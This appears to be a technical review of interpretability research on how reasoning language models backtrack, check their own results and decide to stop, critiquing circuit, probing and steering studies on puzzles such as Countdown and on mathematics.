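*Backtracking is Decorative*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that an internal signal drives backtracking but that the backtracking contributes nothing to accuracy. The decision to change course comes before the model writes "Wait" or "Actually". Removing this signal roughly halved the rate of backtracking and left the share of right answers unchanged. The abstract reports this for several model families and for both mathematical and other reasoning.

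The work also describes a four-part circuit in one model: a sensor, an evaluator that tracks whether the reasoning so far is correct, a gate that combines their outputs, and an actuator that produces the word. In the pencil problem, the evaluator would respond to the line with 398, the gate would combine its output with the sensor's, and the actuator would make "Wait" probable. The abstract attributes only the gate to reinforcement learning.

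The gate is spread widely over the activations. Adding one steering vector, the simplest kind of low-rank change, moves an activation along a single line. Such steering did not recover the gate. Only high-rank changes, which alter many independent directions at once, did. This is consistent with the success of single vectors in the other studies, because a single vector might act on the actuator or on the evaluator's output without reproducing the rule that combines the signals.

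The rule for combining the sensor and the evaluator apparently varies by domain. According to the abstract, a preregistered framework predicted the sign of the gate in every domain tested. If "sign" has its usual meaning, the same internal evaluation can make backtracking more likely in one domain and less likely in another, whereas a plain error monitor would always change the likelihood in the same direction.

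The claims combine parts of two explanations: an internal judgement of correctness helps to trigger backtracking (the error-monitor explanation), but the words that follow have little effect on the answer (the habit explanation). This would be an important result, but the abstract gives no model names, number of problems or margins of error, so readers cannot use it to assess the evidence behind "without changing".

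An ablation could also leave accuracy unchanged even if backtracking matters. Half of the backtracking remained, and it may have been the more useful half. Without the signal, the model might skip checks it had little reason to make but still go back when its trace contains an obvious contradiction. The network might also compensate for the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dormant backup can take over when a main component is removed, which hides that component's importance. Backtracking fell, so no backup fully restored it, but the model might still have corrected its errors another way, for instance by recalculating without first writing "Wait".

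An intervention that halves the number of backtracking phrases in a model's reasoning may not halve the number of real revisions. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts a fixed list of such phrases, but treats the count as a surface measure, suitable for comparing conditions but not for counting real revisions, because nobody had yet checked it against hand labels.

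Averages over many tasks can also hide differences between them. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained models either to search with backtracking or to give solutions directly, on the number game CountDown and Sudoku. Backtracking was not always better than sampling solutions in parallel, and its value depended on features of the task, such as how deep the search had to go. An intervention could therefore harm performance on one kind of problem and have no effect on the rest.

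### How large an effect to expect

Even if backtracking produces every correction, halving it may lower accuracy by only a few points. Suppose that 12% of a model's traces change their answer, and that half of those go from wrong to right. Both figures are illustrative. The first is in line with Cheng and colleagues, who found more than one distinct answer in 11 to 16% of traces. The second is loosely similar to a result in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, where 52% of reversals ended on the right answer, although those models reason in hidden vectors.

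Under these assumptions, backtracking rescues 6% of all traces. If an intervention removes useful and useless backtracks in equal proportion, halving the rate loses half of the rescues:

0.12 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03.

Accuracy would fall by at most about 3 percentage points, say from 80% to 77%. It would fall by less if backtracking also turns some right answers into wrong ones, because the intervention would also prevent half of those errors.

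Detecting a fall of 3 points takes a large experiment. Suppose researchers compare two separate sets of traces, one with the intervention and one without. They use a two-sided test at the 5% level and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of traces needed in each set is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. With 0.80 and 0.77, this gives

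*n* = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,900.

With 500 traces in each set, the experiment would miss the fall in accuracy about four times in five. If a quarter of the answer changes went from right to wrong, the net fall would be 1.5 points, and the experiment would need about 11,500 traces per set. Unless the margin of error is well below 3 points, a report of unchanged accuracy is therefore weak evidence that backtracking is useless.

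The 12% figure may also be too low. It counts traces that propose two different final answers, but a model can correct an intermediate result, such as changing 398 to 408, before it proposes any answer. That trace would contain only one answer and would not be counted, even though the correction decided the outcome. If these cases are common, halving backtracking should lower accuracy by more than 3 points, and a smaller experiment could detect the drop.

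Researchers also need fewer traces if they pair them. They can stop a trace partway and continue it both with and without the intervention, so that differences in problem difficulty no longer add noise. If the two continuations differ in correctness in 6% of pairs, about 520 independent pairs are enough to detect a 3-point fall in accuracy.

Starting continuations where a correction is still needed helps even more. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, unsteered models corrected about 16% of the wrong proposals from which they could demonstrably recover. If halving backtracking also halved that rate, to 8%, about 255 independent continuations with the intervention and 255 without would be enough to detect the drop. Each should start from a different proposal, since continuations of the same trace tend to succeed or fail together.

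## Circuits traced in controlled tasks

Puzzles with simple rules are easier to study than competition problems, because a short program can check whether each step is legal, whether the model has solved the puzzle, and whether a solution is still possible. For competition problems, researchers usually know only the correct final answer, and they rely on another model's labels to find the faulty steps in a trace or the point where backtracking starts. With puzzles, they can collect thousands of traces that reach the same kind of decision and test which parts of the network the decision depends on. The parts that together produce a behaviour, and the connections between them, form a circuit.

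Two kinds of component matter most here. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving each token a weight, with weights that add up to 1. A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time and adds up fixed vectors:

output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + …

The vectors *v* are learned in training, and the weights *m* depend on the current activations. Attention heads can therefore combine two numbers that are far apart in the text, and feed-forward vectors can use the result to make particular words more likely.

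### Comparing a result with a visible target

In the Countdown task, a model must reach a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given numbers. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on this task with the reinforcement-learning recipe of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training narrowed the model's writing to one rigid format, which made the traces easy to analyse. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the model tries 40 − 14 − 20, gets −10 and writes "(not 28)". After three more failures, it reaches 40 × 14 ÷ 20 = 28 and writes "(this works)". A single word, "this" or "not", always marks the verdict, so the researchers examined the activations just before it.

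The researchers first worked backwards from the verdict. Linear probes could tell solved from unsolved attempts with over 90% accuracy in all but the first few layers. The researchers then picked out the 50 feed-forward vectors in each layer closest to the probe's "solved" direction and the 50 closest to its "unsolved" direction. Some of the "solved" vectors promote words such as "exactly" and "correctly", and some of the "unsolved" vectors promote "failed" or "not enough", often in Chinese.

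The researchers also worked forwards from the prompt. Because the prompt contains the target, attention heads could carry out the check by finding an earlier copy of the number the model has just written. When the model had reached the right answer, 33 of its 576 heads put at least 10% of their attention weight on the target. Most are in the first half of the network, before most of the readable verdict vectors. The researchers used only the network's weights to estimate how strongly each head's output would activate the "solved" vectors, then disabled heads in that order, starting with the strongest. The check failed once they had disabled three heads, all in layer 17.

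The model therefore seems to check its result by looking for a matching number in the prompt. When it writes 28, attention heads in the middle of the network find the 28 in the prompt. Their output activates the "solved" feed-forward vectors in later layers, which make "this" more probable than "not". A result of −10 has no match in the prompt, so these vectors stay mostly inactive.

Lee and colleagues tested the parts on 300 problems where the model had found a right answer and recognized it. Turning off the "solved" vectors weakened the verdict without reversing it. The probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70, as different parts of the paper give different figures. Turning off the "unsolved" vectors as well had a larger effect, because the network gives inactive vectors a small negative weight, which makes inactive "unsolved" vectors push slightly towards a verdict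 of success. Disabling the 33 heads, or just the three, made the model reject nearly every right answer and keep trying combinations indefinitely.

This is some of the clearest evidence that an internal check controls what a reasoning model writes next. But the circuit detects right answers rather than wrong ones. Without the three heads, the model's predictions after a right answer look like its predictions after a wrong one, so the model appears to predict "not" by default unless the circuit detects a match. In both this account and the confidence explanation, the model keeps going until a signal lets it stop.

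The circuit also doesn't check the intermediate arithmetic. Comparing a result with the target can reject a wrong result, but it can't locate the error that produced it. In one printed trace, the model has to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. Its first attempt, 87 − 38 − 3, is a solution, but the model miscalculates 87 − 38 as 116, arrives at 113 and writes "(not 46)". It is right to reject 113, but it also discards the solution. On the next line it correctly calculates 87 − 38 as 49 in a different attempt, but doesn't return to the first.

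Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole circuit. When they ranked the heads in other ways, they found other sets, typically of 8 to 17 heads, that also disabled the check when turned off. In the base model, disabling the heads that attend to the target had nearly the same effect, but the three selected heads mattered less.

The researchers repeated the test on the 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1, with five worked examples in the prompt to make it use the same format. They disabled either 552 of its 1,920 heads or a selected 351. The model usually rejected the right answer at first and then took this back, for example with "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues think this hints at a larger verification circuit. A simpler explanation may be that the same heads were working again when the model wrote "Wait", since Lee and colleagues describe disabling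 them at the points where it was about to give a verdict.

### The decision to stop reasoning

An informal forum analysis, not peer-reviewed, reports a similar match at the point where a thinking model ends its reasoning. Its author cut traces of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K at various points and forced the model to answer. The model could typically give the right answer well before the end, after about 30% of the reasoning by one of the post's figures and about half by another. It still kept reasoning until it wrote a sentence stating its final answer. The marker that ends the reasoning became probable only after that sentence, in a single jump.

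Splitting the marker's score into contributions from each component showed that the feed-forward part of layer 27 (of 28) supplied about 40% of the score, and the eight largest contributors together supplied 71%. Disabling the top four feed-forward layers at the ends of sentences left the reasoning coherent, but the model could no longer stop.

The author then inserted sentences into the middle of the reasoning and recorded how often the marker became the most likely next token.

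| Inserted sentence | Reasoning ends next |
|---|---|
| The model's own final answer, once that answer was available | 94% |
| The same sentence, before the answer was available | 16% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A random sentence that states no answer | 0% |

The post interprets this as a gate that opens when the stated answer matches the one the model has already computed. The test with a different number supports some kind of match, but the model might be comparing the sentence with a number already written in its working, as in Countdown. The location of the gate is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Late layers write almost directly to the output, so this method gives them more credit even if earlier layers made the comparison. Attention heads contributed little to the score directly, but they may still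 affect it through later layers, which is mainly how the three decisive heads in Countdown act.

A match can't always be enough to make a model stop, because the models that Cheng and colleagues studied proposed an answer about eight times per trace, usually the same one, and kept going. Qwen3-1.7B may stop so readily because the inserted sentence is worded as a conclusion and the problems are easy. The author reports finding the same kind of gate in Qwen3-8B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, including on harder mathematics.

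Copying the whole state from a real stopping point to an earlier sentence made the model stop there about 99% of the time, while the best single direction produced about a fifth of that effect. Similarly, a single direction did not reproduce the gate in the four-part circuit described in *Backtracking is Decorative*.

*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, the markers that open and close the reasoning seem to act mainly as structural signs. This is compatible with a gate that controls when the closing marker appears. The study also found that attention paths often end at reflection words, which is mild evidence against the view that these words do nothing. However, a head can attend to a token without the answer depending on it.

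### Judging an unfinished search

In Countdown, the model checks an attempt after finishing it. But a model often has to decide whether to backtrack earlier, when it has made no error yet but its current approach may not lead to a solution. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision with a task called ChainSearch, which extends Countdown to six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. The model doesn't have to use every number, but each operation must produce a positive integer. After every operation the trace lists the remaining numbers, and the token BACK restores an earlier list.

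The researchers trained a four-layer model with only 3 million parameters from scratch, first on about 7 million random explorations and then on about 800,000 traces written by a search program. The program ranked its options by adding the number of operations so far to an estimate of the remaining distance to the target. It made this estimate using rules of thumb from human players. The finished model solved 71% of test problems. Below is one of the program's traces, for the target 425.

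| Step | Operation | Numbers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3, 6, 10, 10, 50, 75 |
| 1 | 6 × 75 = 450 | 3, 10, 10, 50, 450 |
| 2 | BACK | 3, 6, 10, 10, 50, 75 |
| 3 | 10 × 50 = 500 | 3, 6, 10, 75, 500 |
| 4 | 500 − 75 = 425 | 3, 6, 10, 425 |

The trace then declares success and gives the expression (10 × 50) − 75.

The main label in the study is reachability. A list of numbers is reachable if some sequence of legal operations leads from it to the target without going back. The list after step 1 is reachable, although the paper gives it as an example of an unreachable one: 3 × 10 = 30, 50 ÷ 10 = 5, and 450 − 30 + 5 gives the target, 425. The mistake may be confined to this example, but if the labels used to train the probes contain the same kind of mistake, the probes learned from partly wrong data.

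Either way, BACK marks a point where the search program turned to another option, not a dead end. In another trace, with the target 202, the program multiplies 8 by 25 to get 200, goes back, tries two other products, returns to 8 × 25 and then adds 2. The same list of numbers leads to BACK the first time and to the solution the second time. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), which uses logic puzzles, explains that two routes to the same state leave the same options open, so the best choice between continuing and backtracking depends on the state alone. A model that imitates the ChainSearch traces is therefore partly learning how this particular program searches, and its use of BACK can't be purely a response to hopeless positions.

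Nwadike and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to predict reachability and whether the final expression would be right. For the final expression, the AUROC was well above chance early in the trace and rose to about 0.94 by the end. Leaving out traces with more than eight BACK tokens made little difference. Some of the rise is expected, because near the end the trace itself shows whether the model has reached the target. The directions for reachability and final correctness were only partly aligned, with cosine similarities of around 0.5 at attention heads.

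The researchers then steered the model along directions built from probe weights, from the average difference between right and wrong cases, or by optimizing a vector to make a right final expression more likely. They varied the layer, component, token position and strength, and compared each steered run with an unsteered run on the same problem. No direction reliably improved the reasoning. On 256 problems, the best results at attention heads came from an optimized vector, which corrected 5 answers and spoiled 3, and from the average difference, which corrected 5 and spoiled 4. Steering all 22 available heads along probe directions corrected 3 answers and spoiled 7. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

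The best of these settings gives a net gain of 2 problems in 256, or 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 2.2 points either way. This rules out a large benefit from that setting but not a small one. The pattern across so many settings makes a reliable benefit unlikely, at least for steering with a single fixed vector.

It is less clear whether the model uses the signal. Pushing the activations towards "reachable" doesn't supply the operation that would make the target reachable. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues added the "solved" direction on a Countdown problem with target 46, the model reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" The direction controlled the model's verdict but didn't help it find a solution. If the model in ChainSearch used the signal to monitor errors, pushing it towards "unreachable" should make BACK more likely. Steering changed how often BACK appeared, but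 with no consistent pattern across methods and positions. This is weak evidence against a simple error monitor in a model that learned to backtrack by imitation.

### Self-verification in the Tower of Hanoi

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* applies the approach to larger thinking models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 20b and 120b. The task is a variant of the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves discs between pegs one at a time and cannot put a larger disc on a smaller one. Both models solve about 95% of the problems at high reasoning effort. The researchers identified six main patterns in the traces, including searching systematically, looking for an analogy and planning strategically as a person might.

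In the strategic episodes, the researchers corrected self-verifications that were wrong and corrupted those that were right. These changes affected the accuracy of the final solution, so later steps depended on the results of the checks.

The researchers also looked for the components responsible for verification, using causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a given component. The gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts, so each feed-forward layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The analysis identified a small set of experts with strong effects on verification, and combining their outputs was enough to make the models verify.

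These findings count against the habit explanation, at least for this puzzle. They are compatible with the claim in *Backtracking is Decorative* that halving backtracking leaves accuracy unchanged, since a model may make many redundant checks and still go wrong when one of them gives a false result. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much the checks matter. The edits show that the models act on their written checks, but not how well the models catch their own mistakes, because a corrupted check is a kind of planted error and a corrected one is outside help.

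### Reversals without words

A model that writes out its steps may backtrack partly because it has learned the phrases. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* avoids this problem by studying Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can reason without writing anything. Huginn passes its activations through the same four layers again and again before it produces a token:

*h*₀ = *P*(*x*), *h*ᵢ = *R*(*h*ᵢ₋₁).

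Here *x* is the question, *P* is the first layers and *R* is the repeated layers. Huginn's training varied the number of repetitions, so its output layers can convert any *h*ᵢ into probabilities for the possible answers. The researchers could therefore track the model's most probable answer through 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions.

When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". The researchers counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three passes in a row and a different answer later did the same and became final. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and in 72% of those, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The paper compares this 72% with a chance level of 25%, but its breakdown covers only the three wrong options, so 33% is the better comparison, and 72% is still more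 than twice that.

Reversal evidently doesn't require a word like "Wait". Its benefit is less clear, since only 52% of the reversals ended on the right answer. The paper attributes the higher accuracy of cases with a reversal to the revision, but it only compares different cases with each other. A more direct test would compare the answers before and after each reversal, including reversals that abandoned a right answer, which the breakdown seems to leave out.

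The researchers changed the difficulty directly by giving Huginn the same questions with different wrong options. Its probabilities took 54% more passes to settle with plausible wrong options than with unrelated ones. When none of the options was right, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 passes. This fits the idea that the model searches until one answer stands out, although here it ran for a fixed number of passes and didn't decide when to stop.

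In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied hierarchical reasoning models, another design that refines an answer over repeated steps. These models could fail on a puzzle with only one unknown cell, and their answers did not improve steadily from step to step. Ren and Liu trace the failures on such simple puzzles to a violation of the fixed-point property, the assumption that a model stays at the solution once it reaches it. A model that lacks this property can therefore change correct answers as well as wrong ones.

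### From puzzles to proofs

Countdown makes checking unusually easy because the prompt contains the number that the result must equal. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification and contrast it with prior-based verification, which depends on general knowledge. They suspect that similar internal signals serve both, but don't know where prior-based verification would arise.

Finding a flaw in a proof is much harder than finding an error in either number puzzle. A flawed proof usually ends with the statement it was meant to establish, so comparing its conclusion with the target would not reveal the flaw. Each line may also be true without following from the line before. The model has to check each inference, and the text may contain nothing to compare it with.

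Even simple arithmetic becomes harder to check when the prompt doesn't contain the correct answer. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) had four small non-thinking models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, judge whether short solutions were valid. For example, a solution might state that 5 + 8 = 13 but conclude that Jane has 16 apples. The circuit for detecting these errors used less than 0.1% of the network's connections and relied heavily on "consistency heads", which compare the numbers as they appear in the text. These heads can detect the mismatch between 13 and 16, but they would find no mismatch if the solution gave 16 in both places.

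The order of the layers makes this worse, because the models made the comparison in their middle layers, before later layers had done most of the work of adding 5 and 8. When the researchers fed activations from later layers back into earlier ones, the models became significantly better at detecting errors.

Writing a calculation out may have a similar effect, because each new token enters the network at the first layer. In the pencil problem, the prompt doesn't state that 17 times 24 is 408. Once the model has multiplied again and written 408, the trace contains both products, and heads that compare numbers could detect that 398 is different. This is speculative, since Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test thinking models. It also wouldn't explain the first "Wait", which comes before the second product.

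Training results also suggest that findings from controlled tasks may not transfer to broader ones. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trained language models to find paths through a hidden network of links. Models that saw only successful paths learned the format but rarely recovered from a wrong turn, while a model trained explicitly on backtracking solved substantially more problems. Results on broader tasks were mixed, and the share of problems solved did not reliably improve.

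A model that solves one puzzle with simple rules can still fail at another. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a thinking model solved a Tower of Hanoi problem that takes 31 moves with near-perfect accuracy, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Current models are far stronger and may no longer fail that puzzle. But the number of moves was evidently a poor guide to how difficult a puzzle was for the model, and the experts that drive verification in gpt-oss on the Tower of Hanoi may not be the ones that drive it on other problems.

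## Comparing models before and after reasoning training

Tracing a circuit in a finished model doesn't show which parts came from reasoning training, so researchers compare the thinking model with its base model, or test copies saved at different stages of training. If nothing in the base model's activations distinguishes 398 from a correct product, training might add detection. If the base model registers the error but can't work out 408, training might add repair. Training might add only the decision to act if the base model can do both but still writes "The answer is 338" because retractions are rare in the texts it learned from.

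### Correction during pretraining

Some ability to correct errors appears before any reasoning training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tested 40 checkpoints, or versions saved during pretraining, of the open OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. In one test, each checkpoint continued from a worked solution with a planted error. In another, it continued from a wrong solution that an OLMo-2 model had written. The researchers added "Wait," after each solution. The six problem sets covered mathematics, code, logic and trivia.

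In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the model recovered from at least one planted error, and in 154 it corrected at least one of its own. A single success is an easy threshold to meet, since some of the sets contain thousands of problems. The trends over pretraining are more informative. Accuracy with planted errors rose steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute (correlations of 0.70 to 0.84). The correlations were only 0.09 to 0.69 for the models' own errors, although checkpoints with more pretraining acknowledged these errors in words more often (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88).

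Models seem to learn to detect errors before they learn to repair them, which is how the researchers interpreted one of the coding tasks, but the experiment's design makes that result more likely. For the models' own errors, the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong, so successful repairs were bound to be rare. Every solution also contained an error, so a checkpoint that had only learned to write "I made a mistake" after "Wait," would show the same rise.

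A further test on school mathematics varied the words after the planted error. Accuracy was lowest with no added words and highest with "Wait, I made a mistake". With "Wait," alone it was close to a weighted average,

accuracy = *e* × *a*₁ + (1 − *e*) × *a*₀,

where *e* is the share of cases in which the checkpoint went on to acknowledge an error, *a*₁ is its accuracy when the added words admit the mistake, and *a*₀ is its accuracy with no added words and no acknowledgement. Once a checkpoint had acknowledged an error, it therefore did about as well as when the text admitted the error for it. For planted errors, at least, much of the difficulty lay in getting the model to treat the solution as wrong.

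### Detection without repair

Experiments that predate DeepSeek-R1 separate error detection from repair more cleanly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which each solution step calculates one quantity from earlier ones. The models' most common mistake was to start on a quantity before calculating everything it depended on. Because a program wrote the problems, the researchers could identify every such mistake with certainty.

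They first trained a model on correct solutions only. A probe that needed only a tiny adjustment to the model could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. When the model made its first mistake in a solution, the probe detected it about 60% of the time, right after the model named the quantity. The model's internal state therefore reflected many of its errors, even though its training data contained none. An earlier part of the series, *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024), traced many of the mistakes to a wrong internal judgement that a quantity was ready or needed. An error monitor that relied on the same judgement would miss those errors.

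Detection alone helped very little. When Ye and colleagues used the probe to send the model back to the end of the previous sentence to retry, accuracy on one set of hard problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Training on corrections worked far better. They inserted wrong quantities into the training solutions, each followed by a token meaning "go back", and trained new models on the same total amount of text. With the highest error rate they tried, 50% at the start of each step, accuracy on the same set reached about 95%. The inserted errors did little harm, because a model trained with a 20% error rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

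The timing of this training mattered. Ye and colleagues took the model that had seen only correct solutions and fine-tuned it on the corrections with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. Accuracy did not significantly improve. Updating all the weights did improve accuracy, but it took about as much training as starting over. They conclude that error correction is a separate skill, which a model can't acquire through a light adjustment.

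That is evidence against the view that training only needs to teach a model when to revise, but it may not generalize beyond this setting. The models went back immediately after naming a quantity, so they never had to locate an error several lines earlier. Ordinary base models are also trained on a lot of text in which people correct mistakes, which may be why Tsui could remove most of one model's blind spot for its own errors with only about 5,000 traces.

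### A direction that only the thinking model acts on

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Jake Ward and colleagues looked for a signal that a base model computes but doesn't act on. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it by distilling DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model wrote 300 traces, and GPT-4o marked where the model backtracked. They then ran the same text through both models and recorded the activations at layer 10 of 32.

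Each model's backtracking vector was computed as in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, but from a few tokens shortly before each backtrack. Tokens about 8 to 13 places before the backtrack gave the most effective vectors. These tokens usually include the start of the sentence before "Wait".

The researchers then added each vector to each model's activations and counted how often the model wrote "wait" and "hmm". Both vectors made the distilled model write these words much more often, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the distilled model's own. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

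Both models therefore seem to compute something at these points that can lead to backtracking, but only the distilled model uses it to backtrack. If so, fine-tuning kept this signal and trained later parts of the network to output "Wait" in response. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The base model's vector did not directly promote "wait" or "but", so it probably represents something computed before the word is chosen. Backtracking vectors from later layers did promote such words, but were less effective for steering.

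The result has other possible explanations. The base model was reading text that the distilled model had written, and that text may already contain signs of hesitation. Any good language model would represent those signs because they help predict what comes next. In that case, the shared direction would represent tentative writing rather than whether a step is right. The similarity of the two vectors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and may leave most directions roughly unchanged.

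The base model's failure to respond also has several possible explanations. The model may lack the link from the signal to a decision to revise. Or it may rarely use the words "wait" and "hmm", and steering may have changed its writing in ways that counting those words didn't detect. The habit explanation would predict the same result, because the reasoning model would have learned the phrases through distillation.

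The backtracking vector increased the distilled model's use of "wait" much more than random noise did. It also had a larger effect than vectors for other kinds of reasoning, such as deduction. But noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often, so general disturbance could account for part of the effect.

The direction that Ward and colleagues found was active throughout the traces, and its strength didn't cleanly track backtracking. Steering with it worked at moderate strengths but not at low ones, so they suspect that it is one of several signals that act together. In a shorter account of the work, they report testing whether the direction represents something like uncertainty, without a clear result. The study covers one distilled model and measures how often it backtracks, not whether it corrects more errors.

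### Lending a base model the thinking model's timing

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a base model could perform like a thinking model if given signals for when to use each kind of reasoning. They built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and the thinking model only processes it. Two of the researchers, Venhoff and Neel Nanda, also worked on the study of Llama-3.1-8B.

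The researchers first sorted the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as applying a known formula, by training a very small sparse autoencoder on the average activations of its sentences. For each category, they then trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the next token the thinking model would choose. When the hybrid solves a problem, both models predict each token. If they agree, the base model continues. If they disagree, the thinking model's activations determine the category, and the researchers add the matching vector to the base model's activations, with a small extra network setting the vector's strength.

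The measure of success is the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base).

On MATH-500, for example, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved 61.1% of problems, the hybrid 81.8% and the thinking model trained by reinforcement learning 95.8%, so the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap between the other two. The table gives recovery for all nine pairs. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a family of open models trained to reason by applying reinforcement learning directly to base models.

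| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | reinforcement | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
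| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | reinforcement | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | reinforcement | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | reinforcement | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| QwQ-32B | both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Recovery averaged 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports an average of 11% for distilled models, but the four distilled pairs in its table average about 8%, and the average reaches 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation also teaches it new skills.

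Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs show that the vectors and the choice of category both matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing categories at random reduced recovery to 20 to 28%, and using random vectors made the hybrid perform worse than the base model. Steering at random positions eliminated the gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and reduced recovery to 28% for the largest model.

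Steering could in principle pass on the answers, even though these hybrids steer only about 5 to 12% of tokens. The researchers argue that this share is too small, but forty steered tokens with ten vectors to choose from could carry up to 133 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about ten. Nothing suggests that the hybrid works this way, but the thinking model does contribute more than timing, because it also helps detect errors. Suppose the base model has written 398 and is about to continue, while the thinking model, given the same text, predicts "Wait". The disagreement signals that something may be wrong. The "when" in the paper's title therefore includes both detecting the error and deciding to act on it. High recovery suggests that the base model can repair the error, but not that it could have detected it.

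Some of the recovered gap may have little to do with reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model outscored the 32-billion one on all three problem sets, so the larger model's scores probably understate what it can do. It may have left solutions unfinished or presented its answers badly, and steering could also fix those problems. On the harder MATH problems, where the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models had more to gain from reasoning, the hybrids recovered only 49 to 60% of the gap.

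The comparison between training methods is also confounded by other differences between the models. On MATH-500, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 93% and its reinforcement-trained counterpart scored 59%, although the paper treats distilled and reinforcement-trained models as similar in performance. They also started from different base models. The 32-billion-parameter models are more fairly matched, and reinforcement learning still gave much higher recovery for them. The researchers acknowledge that low recovery for distilled models could reflect a failure of their vectors rather than new skills in the models.

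Ward and colleagues found the shared backtracking direction in the Llama 8B pair, a distilled pair that showed almost no recovery. The results are compatible, since a base model can contain a useful signal and still be unable to use it, even with steering. But they make it hard to say that distillation taught this model only when to revise.

### Why the same training helps one model more than another

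If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing behaviour, its success should depend on what the base model already does. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on the Countdown number puzzle. Both started with low accuracy. Qwen's solutions became longer and more accurate from about step 30, and its accuracy reached roughly 60% after 250 steps, while Llama's reached about 30%.

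Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' outputs: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, especially checking and backtracking. To test whether this caused the difference, they fine-tuned the models on example solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then repeated the reinforcement learning.

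Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen when the examples contained backtracking. Examples with wrong final answers worked as well as those with right ones. Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30 to 35%, so longer output alone did not explain the gain. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and checking but reduced the other two. Llama also caught up after further pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for these behaviours.

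The wrong examples also worked, which is good evidence that the models learned a method rather than a set of solutions. It is less certain that backtracking was essential, because all five sets of meaningful examples contained it and the experiment did not compare them with equally detailed solutions that never go back. Countdown also rewards trying many combinations and comparing each result with the target, which a model can learn to do without getting better at finding its own mistakes. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and just tried the next combination.

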